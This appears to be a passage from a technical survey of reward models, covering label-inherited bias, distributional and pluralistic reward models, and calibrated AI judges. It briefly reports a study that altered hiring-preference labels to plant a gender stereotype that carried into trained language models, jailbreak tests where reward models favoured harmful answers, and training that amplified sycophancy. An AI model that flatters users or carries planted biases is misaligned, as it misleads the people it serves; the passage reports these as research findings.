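Reward models with different base models can pick up the same bias from their labels. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) changed some of the labels on 400 preference pairs about hiring to favour the recommendation that fitted a gender stereotype. They further trained five reward models, built on DeBERTa, Llama and Gemma, on these labels. They then trained language models on the responses that the reward models selected, and the bias largely carried over. At the strongest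 setting, every label favoured the stereotype, which is far more extreme than ordinary preference data. The experiment shows that shared labels can make reward models agree, but it does not measure how much of their existing agreement comes from shared labels.

Fulay and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets of true and false statements, after removing the small amount of political content they found. The models still leaned left in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size, which suggests that a reward model can lean left without being trained on political labels. A simple model based on short word sequences reproduced the pattern on only one dataset, so the wording of the training statements probably doesn't explain most of the lean. Pretraining is a plausible source, but all the reward models started from Pythia, so the results don't show whether other base models would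 lean the same way.

Reward models with a common origin can still disagree. INF-ORM-70B and Skywork-8B both start from Llama 3.1, and INF-ORM-70B's developer adapted its preference data from Skywork's. In the occupation sentences, INF-ORM-70B scored the "she" version higher in 47% of pairs and Skywork-8B in 27%, so they disagreed on at least a fifth of the pairs.

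## Reward models that predict a spread of opinion

If a reward model gives a neutral answer about abortion a middling score, it may have learned that everyone finds the answer acceptable, or that half of people like it and half hate it. A distributional reward model can distinguish these cases, which a single score can't, because it predicts a spread of scores for each response. If these predictions are accurate, researchers could use them to find the prompts that divide people without collecting several labels for every pair.

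### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, including who the annotator is, which instructions they followed, and momentary lapses of judgement. Its main example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the chatbot's users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The reward model isn't given users' incomes, so it learns to give information about the grant a low score for everyone.

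Suppose the grant information is worth 10 points to a low-income student and nothing to anyone else, while other content is worth 1 point to everybody. If 20% of users are low-income students, the grant information is worth 2 points on average, but 80% of users vote against it. Votes record which response people prefer but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses correctly by average value using votes alone.

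They also prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such votes ranks responses by their Borda count. In an election, a candidate's Borda count goes up by one point each time a voter ranks a rival lower. Here, a response's Borda count is the share of votes it wins, averaged over its rivals. The proof assumes unlimited votes and annotators who compare every pair of responses equally often.

A response's Borda count depends on which other responses it is ranked against. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

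| Response | Votes won against A | Votes won against B | Votes won against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most people prefer A to B, but B has the higher Borda count because everyone prefers it to C. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all these votes scores B about 0.3 higher than A. If another developer asks the same people only about A and B, the resulting model scores A 0.41 higher. So two reward models can conflict even when both are trained on the same people's preferences, because their datasets contain different responses. This can happen only if the annotators disagree with each other, since adding C couldn't reverse A and B if everyone ranked the three responses the same way.

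The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 40% and A wins.

### Learning a spread from votes

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose two designs for a distributional reward model. One predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and treats a person's score for the response as a random draw from the corresponding normal distribution. The probability that a person prefers A is then

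P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training uses the same penalty as for a Bradley-Terry model, but a wide spread can now bring the prediction close to 50% even if the two means are far apart.

The other design uses a fixed set of evenly spaced scores and predicts a probability for each one. The probability that a person prefers A is the chance that a score drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's, with ties counting as half. In both designs, the spread is supposed to represent hidden context rather than uncertainty from limited data, so it should remain even with unlimited data.

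To test this, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset from Anthropic in which the hidden context is known. Annotators judged half the pairs by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful, but the reward model doesn't see which instruction applied. They measured the effect with

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average predicted variance)

which is lower when hidden context matters more. For the mean-and-variance design, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half and 0.53 on the two combined. The measure is rough, because the variance of the means includes differences between prompts, which preference pairs leave undetermined. Still, the design with fixed scores showed the same drop.

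Siththaranjan and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on each half of the data and tested both on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained for helpfulness preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 52.4% of pairs, and the model trained for harmlessness did so in 3.7%, so the two disagreed on at least 48.7% of the pairs. The two halves contain different prompts as well as different instructions, so the instructions may not account for all of the disagreement.

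A helpful but harmful response should have a wide predicted spread, with a low score at the bottom end. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution instead of the mean. With the fixed-score model, this cut the share of pairs in which the harmful answer ranked higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

These results show that a predicted spread can reflect a conflict between two sets of instructions, but not that it can identify pairs on which people following the same instructions disagree.

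A spread learned from forced votes also cannot explain why people differ, because the same votes could equally come from two fixed camps, from people whose preferences change, or from people with no preference. Saravanan and colleagues point out that these cases call for different actions. A developer might personalise responses for people with lasting differences, ask for more information when many people have no preference, and average out the rest as noise. In their simulations, a rule that used only forced votes was about as accurate as random guessing at choosing among these actions.

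### A mean and variance for graded preferences

Zhang and colleagues train their distributional models on all the individual labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including ties and the difference between slight and significant preferences. Their mean-variance model also predicts μ and σ for each response, but it allows for correlation between an annotator's two scores:

r_A − r_B ~ Normal(mean = μ_A − μ_B, variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

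If two responses are nearly identical, a person who dislikes one will dislike the other, so much of the spread cancels when the model subtracts one score from the other. The correlation ρ between the two scores accounts for this. During training, ρ equals the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1.

The model then converts the difference into labels. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training minimises the KL divergence between the predicted and actual shares of the five labels.

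Suppose μ_A is 3.5, μ_B is 3.0, σ_A is 2 and σ_B is 1. One of four annotators calls the pair a tie and the constant is 1, so ρ is 0.25. The difference has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 4 + 1 − 2 × 0.25 × 2 × 1 = 4, so its standard deviation is 2. A significant preference for A requires a difference of at least 1.5, which is half a standard deviation above the mean and has a probability of 31%. The table gives all five probabilities, along with those for a second prediction with the same means but a σ of 0.5 for both responses.

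| Prediction | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide spread | 31% | 19% | 19% | 15% | 16% |
| Narrow spread | 5% | 45% | 45% | 5% | under 0.1% |

A Bradley-Terry model with a margin of 0.5 would predict that 62% of people prefer A in both cases. But if two of the four annotators find A significantly better, one calls a tie and one finds B significantly better, the wide prediction fits much better. Its KL divergence from the votes is 0.44, compared with 1.25 for the narrow one. (Both figures include a step in which Zhang and colleagues add 0.05 to each predicted share and rescale, so that none is zero.)

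New pairs have no votes, so the model can't use ρ to detect division. It calculates

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

and treats low values as a sign that people will disagree. Zhang and colleagues chose the constant λ using 500 separate examples. If λ were 0.5, the pair with the wide spread would score −1 and the pair with the narrow spread would score 0.

### Five ratings instead of a curve

The second design uses HelpSteer2's ratings directly. For each response, the model predicts what share of annotators would give it each rating from 1 to 5. Responses rank by their average predicted rating. To measure how divisive a response is, Zhang and colleagues multiply the predicted share of 1s by the predicted share of 5s.

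For example, a response might get 30% 1s, 40% 5s and 10% of each rating in between. Its average is 3.2 and its divisiveness is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Another response might get 5%, 15%, 40%, 35% and 5% for ratings 1 through 5. Its average is also 3.2, but its divisiveness is only 0.0025. The measure is built to find extreme splits, so a response that half of annotators rated 2 and half rated 4 would score zero.

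The table compares both designs with ordinary reward models on accuracy and on AUROC for distinguishing strongly divided pairs from agreed ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority verdicts | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
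| Mean-variance, Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-variance, Zhang and colleagues' loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Zhang and colleagues' mean-variance model detects divided opinion better than the single-score models and predicts preferences just as accurately. The five-rating model detects divided opinion best on HelpSteer2, but its accuracy is about two points lower.

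These are still weak detectors. If a detector's scores are normally distributed with equal spread for divided and agreed pairs, a threshold that wrongly flags 20% of agreed pairs would catch about a third of the strongly divided ones at an AUROC of 0.615, and 38% at 0.648. The MultiPref test is also small, so the gap between 0.615 and 0.549 could be due to chance.

The low accuracy of the older loss may be due more to this particular setup than to the method. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' own experiment, their mean-and-variance model was right on 68.4% of helpfulness pairs, about the same as an ordinary reward model.

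This is a direct comparison with real annotators, which most work on distributional reward models lacks. But Zhang and colleagues report only one AUROC per dataset, so the results don't show whether the models detect disputes over refusals better than disputes over length. They also don't show whether separately trained reward models disagree more on the flagged pairs.

### What the five-rating model flags

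Zhang and colleagues came closer to separating the causes when they applied the five-rating model to WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. They took responses from the five highest-rated language models, calculated how divisive each response was, and averaged the five values for each prompt. Then they read the 50 most divisive prompts, about 5% of the benchmark.

Of these, 21 (42%) involved a dispute over whether to comply or refuse, and 8 (16%) involved an underspecified request. In all of those 21 cases, WildBench's AI judge gave the higher score to the response that complied.

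The three most divisive prompts asked for a description of a person in a linked photo, a violent and suggestive story about two video game characters, and the solution to an integral shown in an image. The photo and integral prompts themselves have little to do with morals. One language model wrote that it couldn't view images, while another evaluated the integral. The three least divisive prompts included one about how governments could encourage walkable cities where cars come second. Many people disagree about that topic, but both published responses offer a list of strategies, which may have left little to argue about.

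The researchers looked only at the top of the ranking, so the 42% doesn't estimate the share of all prompts, or even of all divisive prompts, that involve a dispute over refusals. If 30 of 1,000 prompts involved such a dispute and 21 of those reached the top 50, the rate would be 42% in the top 50 but 3% overall.

The model's measure of divisiveness probably also favours refusals, because a person who wants an answer may give a refusal the lowest rating while a person who thinks the request is dangerous may give it the highest. A response that is a little too long is more likely to get a mixture of 3s and 4s, which barely counts as divisive. In Zhang and colleagues' sample of divided HelpSteer2 pairs, only 4% involved a choice between complying and refusing, while 44% involved verbosity. The five-rating model learned from HelpSteer2, so the high share of refusals among its top prompts must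 come from the WildBench material, the scoring rule or both.

The researchers searched the 50 prompts for these two causes and gave no counts for style or contested values. They also didn't ask new annotators to rate the responses, so the test shows what the model predicts will divide people but not whether those predictions are right.

### Distributions with several peaks

A normal distribution has one peak, so it describes a polarised group poorly. If half of people rate a response 1 and the other half rate it 5, the normal distribution with the same mean peaks at 3, a rating nobody gave. The reward model then appears to predict that most people are indifferent.

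Quantile reward models predict the scores below which given shares of the ratings fall, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, so no curve has to be chosen in advance. Training for the 90th percentile penalises an estimate that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the estimate up until 90% of ratings fall below it. For the polarised group, the 40th percentile would be 1 and the 60th would be 5, and this jump shows the gap in the middle.

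*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses of this method. The percentiles can come out in an impossible order, with the 40th above the 50th, and the estimates are unstable at the extremes. Public quantile models include QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 and QRM-Gemma-2-27B. Across six benchmark scores, the Llama model averaged 64.1 and the larger Gemma model 60.1. These benchmarks test which response a model prefers, so they don't show whether its percentiles match the spread of human ratings.

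A reward model can also allow several peaks by predicting probabilities for ordered score levels, as the five-rating model does. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that such a model can capture conflicting labels from annotators. It also treats the width of the distribution as a measure of the model's confidence. A developer who sees a wide distribution would therefore need to know whether it came from disagreement among annotators or from the model's low confidence.

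Wang and colleagues borrow a technique from image generators. A frozen language model reads the prompt and response, and a small network starts with random numbers and turns them into a plausible set of ratings over ten steps. Repeating this with different random numbers produces a sample of ratings, 32 in most of their experiments. The network learns by taking a real rating, mixing it with noise,

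noisy rating = √a × rating + √(1 − a) × noise

and predicting the noise, for values of a between 0 and 1. Nothing in this procedure limits the number of peaks.

Wang and colleagues compared these samples with the individual ratings in HelpSteer2. For helpfulness, annotators' ratings of the same response differed by at least two points 43% of the time. The predictions had several peaks more often when people were more divided:

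| Human ratings of helpfulness | Predictions with several peaks |
|---|---|
| Differ by at most 1 point | 37.6% |
| Differ by at least 2 points | 55.5% |
| Include both low and high ratings | 63.2% |

The trend is clear, but the model also often predicts several peaks where people nearly agree. From these figures, about 53% of the responses with several predicted peaks have ratings that differ by at least two points, compared with 43% of all responses. Using the number of peaks as a yes-or-no detector of such differences gives an AUROC of 0.59. This is similar to Zhang and colleagues' results on HelpSteer2, although the task differs somewhat.

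Another comparison used a baseline that predicts the same overall distribution of ratings for every response. The diffusion model was closer than this baseline to the human ratings of helpfulness on all three distance measures. For correctness, it was closer on one measure and slightly further on the other two.

Some of the predicted spread seems to come from the model's lack of knowledge. Wang and colleagues used the overlap between the top two candidates' scores to find uncertain choices. On a mathematics benchmark, discarding the 30% most uncertain choices raised accuracy from 50.8% to 57.0%, the largest gain among five tests of correctness. People don't disagree about the answer to an equation as a matter of opinion, so the overlap can't just represent divided opinion.

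Wang and colleagues separated their results by the quality that annotators rated, but not by contested values, ambiguity or style. The share of predictions with several peaks rose almost identically for correctness (from 37.6% to 62.0%) and helpfulness. In MultiPref, annotators gave fully consistent harmlessness labels on 87% of pairs, but took opposite sides on helpfulness for 43%. Most of the pairs probably contained nothing harmful, so the consistent harmlessness labels don't show that people agree about difficult safety questions.

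### AI judges that predict the vote

An AI judge can predict a split vote by stating a probability. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma and Qwen models to read two responses and write the probability that a person would prefer the second.

One of their methods needs only a single vote per pair. If the judge states a probability p, and the vote y is 1 for the second response and 0 for the first, the judge receives a reward of

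1 − (p − y)²

Suppose 70% of people prefer the second response. A judge that predicts 0.7 scores 0.91 when the vote goes to the second response and 0.51 when it goes to the first, for an average of 0.79. Predicting 1.0 scores an average of 0.70, and predicting 0.5 scores 0.75. The judge gets its highest average score by predicting the true share, even though each pair has only one vote.

This training reduced the mean squared error of Gemma's stated probabilities from 0.126 to 0.076, which corresponds to a typical error of about 28 percentage points. Some of that remaining error is noise in the target, since each test pair had only ten votes. Li and colleagues also found that one vote on each of 50,000 prompts worked better than ten votes on each of 5,000, but the training methods also differed, so the number of prompts may not be the only reason.

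All these votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that Li and colleagues prompted to adopt randomly chosen personas. The judges therefore learned from one language model's simulation of how people differ. Gemini may exaggerate differences that fit a persona and miss others.

Li and colleagues tested the trained Gemma judge against human labels on PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 response pairs. Three people had labelled each pair, but the test used only their majority verdict, which the judge matched 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. This shows that the judge is better at picking the popular response, but the test didn't measure whether it can identify when people are split. The results also aren't broken down by the cause of disagreement.

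The order of the responses can also create a false impression of uncertainty. When Li and colleagues swapped the two responses, Qwen's verdicts were consistent only 50% of the time before training and 90% after.

### Fixing the scale of the spread

Predicted spreads are hard to compare between prompts because votes don't determine their scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves this for models that predict a mean and variance from ordinary votes. If two responses have mean scores of 1 and 0, both with a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts that 76% of people prefer the first. Multiplying all four numbers by ten gives the same prediction.

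The multiplier can vary by prompt, because no preference pair compares responses to different prompts. A model could double every mean and standard deviation for questions about immigration and halve them for questions about cooking without changing any predicted vote. So a wider spread on immigration wouldn't show that people are more divided about it. Zhang and colleagues' mean-variance model largely avoids this problem because its cut-offs for ties and significant preferences are fixed at 0.5 and 1.5, so multiplying all its means and standard deviations by ten would make it predict far fewer ties.

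The paper's solution is to add two yes-or-no labels for each response, called anchors. They record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold, τ₁, and a high one, τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which the cumulative normal distribution equals the probabilities of exceeding each threshold. Then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + σz₁

For example, suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people place a response above the low threshold and 50% place it above the high one, z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so σ is 2 and μ is 1. If only 69% place it above the low threshold, z₁ is about 0.5. μ is still 1, but σ rises to 4 because more people think the response is very poor.

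In the experiments on real preference data, however, the anchors come from a single Skywork reward model or a DeepSeek model acting as a judge, not from a group of people. The thresholds are the 25th and 75th percentiles of that model's scores, and each response gets one fixed pair of labels per source. If the new model could predict those labels perfectly, the anchors would push its spread towards zero, no matter how much people disagreed. The spread may therefore partly measure how hard the Skywork or DeepSeek model is to predict.

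Anchors from Skywork raised the RewardBench score of a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref from 73.2% to 82.1%. But Skywork itself scores 93.1%, so the new model may simply have learned better judgement from a stronger one. The paper directly tests the accuracy of the predicted spread only in simulations, where the true spread is known. In those tests, anchors helped recover both the mean and the spread. On real data, the paper shows that anchors make the predicted mean and spread less correlated, but it does not compare the predicted spread with how much annotators disagree.

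One of its four training datasets, PersonalLLM, records disagreement between reward models. Ten reward models scored about eight responses to each prompt, and the paper treats each model as a voter, so they might split seven to three over a pair of responses. A distributional model trained on these votes is learning to predict where reward models disagree. The paper reports only the distributional model's accuracy and calibration on general benchmarks, and doesn't examine which topics split the ten reward models. It also discards every evenly split pair before training, including those that split the ten reward models five to five.

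## Reward models built for different people

A distributional reward model can predict that 30% of people will dislike a response, but not which people. Pluralistic reward models are built to predict preferences separately for each person or group, so the same response can score high for one user and low for another. This disagreement is intended, and it may reflect values, style or neither, depending on what the model has learned about its users.

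### A hidden variable for each user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, give the reward model an extra input, z, a list of numbers that represents the user. An encoder network reads a few preference pairs that the user has labelled and produces a probability distribution over z. The reward model then scores responses using a value of z drawn from that distribution, and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

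P(this user prefers A to B) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

Training favours values of z that help predict the user's other choices and penalises distributions over z that are far from a fixed prior.

Large preference datasets from varied people didn't exist yet, so Poddar and colleagues invented users. In one test, two users rank four kinds of pet and disagree only about the middle two. In another, one user always prefers the more helpful response and the other always prefers the more honest one, and the researchers kept only pairs on which the two disagree. A model that can't distinguish these users can average at most 50% accuracy, and an ordinary reward model built on GPT-2 scored 49.8%. The version with z scored 74.8%. If both users judged the same pairs, that version must prefer different responses for the two users on at least 49.5% of them. With four invented users, its advantage was smaller.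 It scored 61.5%, and the ordinary model scored 53.5%.

Users with different preferences can also end up with indistinguishable values of the hidden variable z, and the model then cannot treat them differently. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives examples of this.

### Prototypes and groups

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) represents each response as a point in a space. Each user has an ideal point in the same space and tends to prefer whichever response is closer to it. This ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes. Everyone shares the space and the prototypes, so the model only has to learn the weights for a new user.

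Suppose the space measured only length, with prototypes at 50 and 350 words. A user with weights of 70% and 30% would have an ideal length of 140 words and prefer a 100-word answer to a 200-word one. A user with equal weights would have an ideal length of 200 words and prefer the longer answer.

Chen and colleagues tested this partly on semi-synthetic data built from personas. They argue that the rigid rubrics used to build existing preference datasets remove many of the differences between people before training begins.

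In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) train a complete reward model for each group without knowing in advance which annotators belong to which group. They assign each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to that person's choices, retrain each model on its own annotators' labels, and repeat. They then train a language model to raise the average reward of whichever group currently has the lowest. This last step needs scores on a common scale, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide, so a group could look satisfied only because its reward model adds a high constant to every score.

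The method's larger experiments used GPT-4 to simulate three pairs of groups:

| One group prefers | The other group prefers |
|---|---|
| Answers an elementary school student could easily understand | Answers only a PhD student in the field could understand |
| Concise answers | Very informative answers |
| Friendly, funny answers | Unfriendly answers |

After four rounds, the procedure had sorted every simulated user correctly. But all three contrasts are about style, and GPT-4 had explicit instructions to follow them, so these users were probably much easier to sort than real people.

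The experiments show how a single reward model can fail a minority. When the two groups in the first row were equal in size, one reward model matched 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, a single model matched 71.6% of the first group's choices and 42.0% of the second's. Training a separate model for each group avoids this problem but doesn't use what the groups have in common. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) tries to fix that by giving all the groups a shared set of features.

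### Matching the split among annotators

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a set of reward models that split between two responses in the same proportions as people do, without modeling individual users or groups. The set is perfectly calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the share of models that score A higher equals the share of people who prefer A. Some models can count more than others toward that share.

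Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B, and the set contains ten models with equal weights. Seven models should score A higher and three should score B higher. If eight score A higher, the squared error is (0.8 − 0.7)², or 0.01. If all ten do, the error is 0.09. That is also the lowest error a single model can achieve, because all the weight goes to whichever response it scores higher.

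The ten models form 45 pairs, and 7 × 3 = 21 of those pairs disagree, a rate of 47%. On a comparison that splits people 90 to 10, the rate would be 20%. This design therefore makes model disagreement follow annotator disagreement, which ordinary reward training doesn't guarantee.

A fairly small set of reward models is enough to estimate the share p of people who prefer response A to response B. If each model copied the preferences of one randomly chosen person, the expected squared error for k models would be p(1 − p)/k. This never exceeds 1/(4k), so with 25 models it would be at most 0.01. In practice, nobody can copy a person's preferences exactly, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even when every vote share is known.

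They therefore build the set one model at a time. The first model trains on the vote shares, and each later model trains on the remaining error. If the first model ranks A above B on the 70/30 pair, the remaining error is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, which pushes the second model to rank B higher. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would then match this pair exactly. Other pairs split people differently, so a real dataset needs more than two models.

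In many cases on four datasets, sets of two to four models built on Llama 3 8B had a lower error than the best possible single model. That comparison counts only which response the single model prefers. A single Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 70/30 split, with a reward margin of 0.85, so the result doesn't show that the set predicts votes better than one reward model's probabilities. The set has an advantage when it is used to train language models. If 70% of people prefer response A and 30% prefer B, optimising one reward favours A, while optimising ten separate rewards would give seven language models that favour A and three that favour B.

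One of the four datasets, PersonalLLM, uses ten existing reward models as its voters, so it gives a rough idea of how often such models conflict. On average, 76% of the voters side with the majority. This means two of these reward models disagree on 27% to 41% of pairs, depending on how the splits are distributed. That is more than the 19% to 22% for models that differ only in their seeds, though PersonalLLM was built for research on personalisation and its prompts may be unusually divisive.

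A model's vote doesn't show whose preferences it reflects, so the three dissenting models in the example may not represent a real minority. To see how the models in a trained set differ, Halpern and colleagues had each of the first five choose a favourite from 100 responses to prompts from PRISM. For a prompt about whether the Bible is based on facts, all five chose a cautious, neutral answer. One was a single short sentence, while others focused on spiritual guidance or on which parts historians have confirmed. The researchers picked the published examples by hand, and say the chosen responses differed in tone, emphasis and proposed actions. All 100 responses came from the same language model, so there may have been no partisan answer to choose.

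### Giving a model the user's values and style

A developer can also use one reward model for everyone and describe each user in the prompt. Ghate and colleagues designed EVALUESTEER to test this. They paired each of 18 sets of values from World Values Survey respondents with each of 16 sets of style preferences, making 288 user profiles. The style preferences cover length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. A full profile contains about 200 statements about values and four about style.

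Each of 24 questions has four replies, one for each combination of two opposing stances and two styles. These replies form six pairs. In four pairs the stances differ, and the reply that fits the user's values normally counts as correct. In the other two pairs, only the style differs.

| Information about the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 42% for the model that did best with a full profile |
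| Values only, or style only | An average gain of about 12% over no information |
| Values and style | At most 75% |
| Only the relevant values and style (the "oracle") | Over 99% for the best models |

The best model was right on 75% of pairs, less than the 83% a model would get by following the user's values perfectly and ignoring style. A model that followed only the user's style preferences, and guessed when both replies had the same style, would be right on 67%. It would correctly judge both style pairs, the pair where style and values favour the same reply, and, on average, one of the two pairs with matching styles.

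The oracle result partly reflects how the data was selected, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly when given the relevant information. Still, a gap of about 25 points suggests that models have difficulty finding the relevant statements in a long profile. Lower accuracy also allows more disagreement, since two models that are each 75% accurate can disagree on up to half of the pairs, compared with up to 2% for two models at 99%.

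The two trained reward models did better on style preferences, while the four language models acting as judges gained more from information about values. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-4.1-Mini's accuracy by 5 to 6 points when it had information about values. When style and values conflicted, the models tended to follow style. This bias was strongest in Skywork's Qwen-based reward model, which chose the reply in the user's preferred style 46.6 points more often. The bias remained when Ghate and colleagues supplied four statements of each kind, so the length of the value profile doesn't explain it.

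Reward models also have trouble matching style to a request. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models and AI judges on 1,097 tasks, each with four replies that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each reply has its own version of the request, written so that only that reply fits. For a question about armed robbery, one version asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suited to a safety workshop for teenagers.

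Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B did best on pairs, choosing the right reply 70.0% of the time. A large Qwen3 judge was best at picking the right reply out of four, at 49.3% (guessing would get 25%). Across three wordings of a request with the same meaning, the Skywork model ranked the four replies identically only 58% of the time. Some conflicts between models on such requests may therefore come from phrasing rather than different preferences. Language models wrote the requests and replies, and the benchmark deliberately varies style, so it can't show whether reward models adapt to a user's values.

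### What separates real users

In most of these tests, the researchers themselves created the differences between users. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) does this too, building pairs of responses that follow or violate a user's own rubric. Detecting these differences shows that a method can work, but not how real people differ.

Two large datasets, PRISM and the newer Community Alignment, record each person's preferences separately. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes how people in both datasets talk to language models, usually about topics they choose, and label the responses to their own prompts. PRISM's users rate each response, while Community Alignment's users pick their favourite of four.

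Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for personal differences in both datasets. Their reward model gives user u the score

score = e · V(w + d_u)

where e is the list of numbers that a frozen Skywork reward model produces for the prompt and response, V is a small set of shared directions, w contains weights common to everyone, and d_u is the user's personal adjustment. Setting every d_u to zero leaves one reward model for the whole population, so the change in accuracy measures what the personal part contributes.

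The personal adjustments had no measurable effect on accuracy. Among 200 Community Alignment users, with a median of 225 pairs each, removing the adjustments changed accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19. The result was the same when the test was limited to users with at least 250 pairs. On both datasets, scores fitted to one user predicted that user's choices about as well as scores fitted to another user.

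Adapting to new users didn't help either. With five labelled pairs from a new user, predictions were 1.2 points worse than with the common score, and the difference disappeared as the number of pairs grew. The common score itself beat the original Skywork model by about 3 points, including on people whose labels weren't used to train it.

The method finds strong differences between users when they exist. On 60 invented users, many of whom wanted opposite things, a user's own scores beat another user's by 40 points. When Eldagla and colleagues also planted opposing preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

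The invented groups in earlier work differed mostly in style, and the best test on real people found no reliable differences in either values or style. People's shared preferences were easier to describe. The part of the common score that the Skywork model lacked was associated with confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity and formatting, several of which are stylistic. These associations are weak, and the one with diversity disappeared when a different language model wrote the examples used to define each concept.

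### Noise, visible traits and rare disagreements

A sceptic could conclude that personal reward models learn noise or a few obvious traits. LoRe, an earlier personal reward model, is an example. A bug in its published code formatted rejected responses as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, and chosen ones as plain text, so the model could identify the chosen response by its punctuation. It was about 98% accurate on new pairs. After Eldagla and colleagues corrected the formatting, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe matched 99.5% of its training pairs but only 61% of new ones, so much of what it learned about its users was noise.

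One reply to this objection is that differences in values may affect only a few prompts. If 2% of Community Alignment pairs were contested and personal adjustments raised accuracy on them by 10 points, overall accuracy would rise by only 0.2 points. That is about the size of the standard deviation, so Eldagla and colleagues would probably have missed it. This reply is weaker for PRISM, which has many prompts about values, but PRISM also has much less data per user. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes another personal reward model, notes how few dialogues each PRISM user has.

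The frozen Skywork model may also fail to represent the differences that matter. Eldagla and colleagues tested only that model and acknowledge that weaker or differently encoded preferences could exist. People who choose their own topics rarely judge the same responses, and someone's choices about recipes may reveal little about how they would judge an answer on immigration. A fairer test would have everyone label the same pairs of responses, some differing only in stance and others only in style, and compare how much adjusting the model to each person improves predictions for each kind of pair.

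Another reply is that people like the results of training on PRISM. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that they consistently preferred language models fine-tuned on PRISM's preferences, without knowing which model they were judging. But that training also amplified sycophancy and relationship-seeking, which may appeal to many users. People could therefore prefer the tuned models because of tastes they share, even if the training captured little about how their preferences differ.
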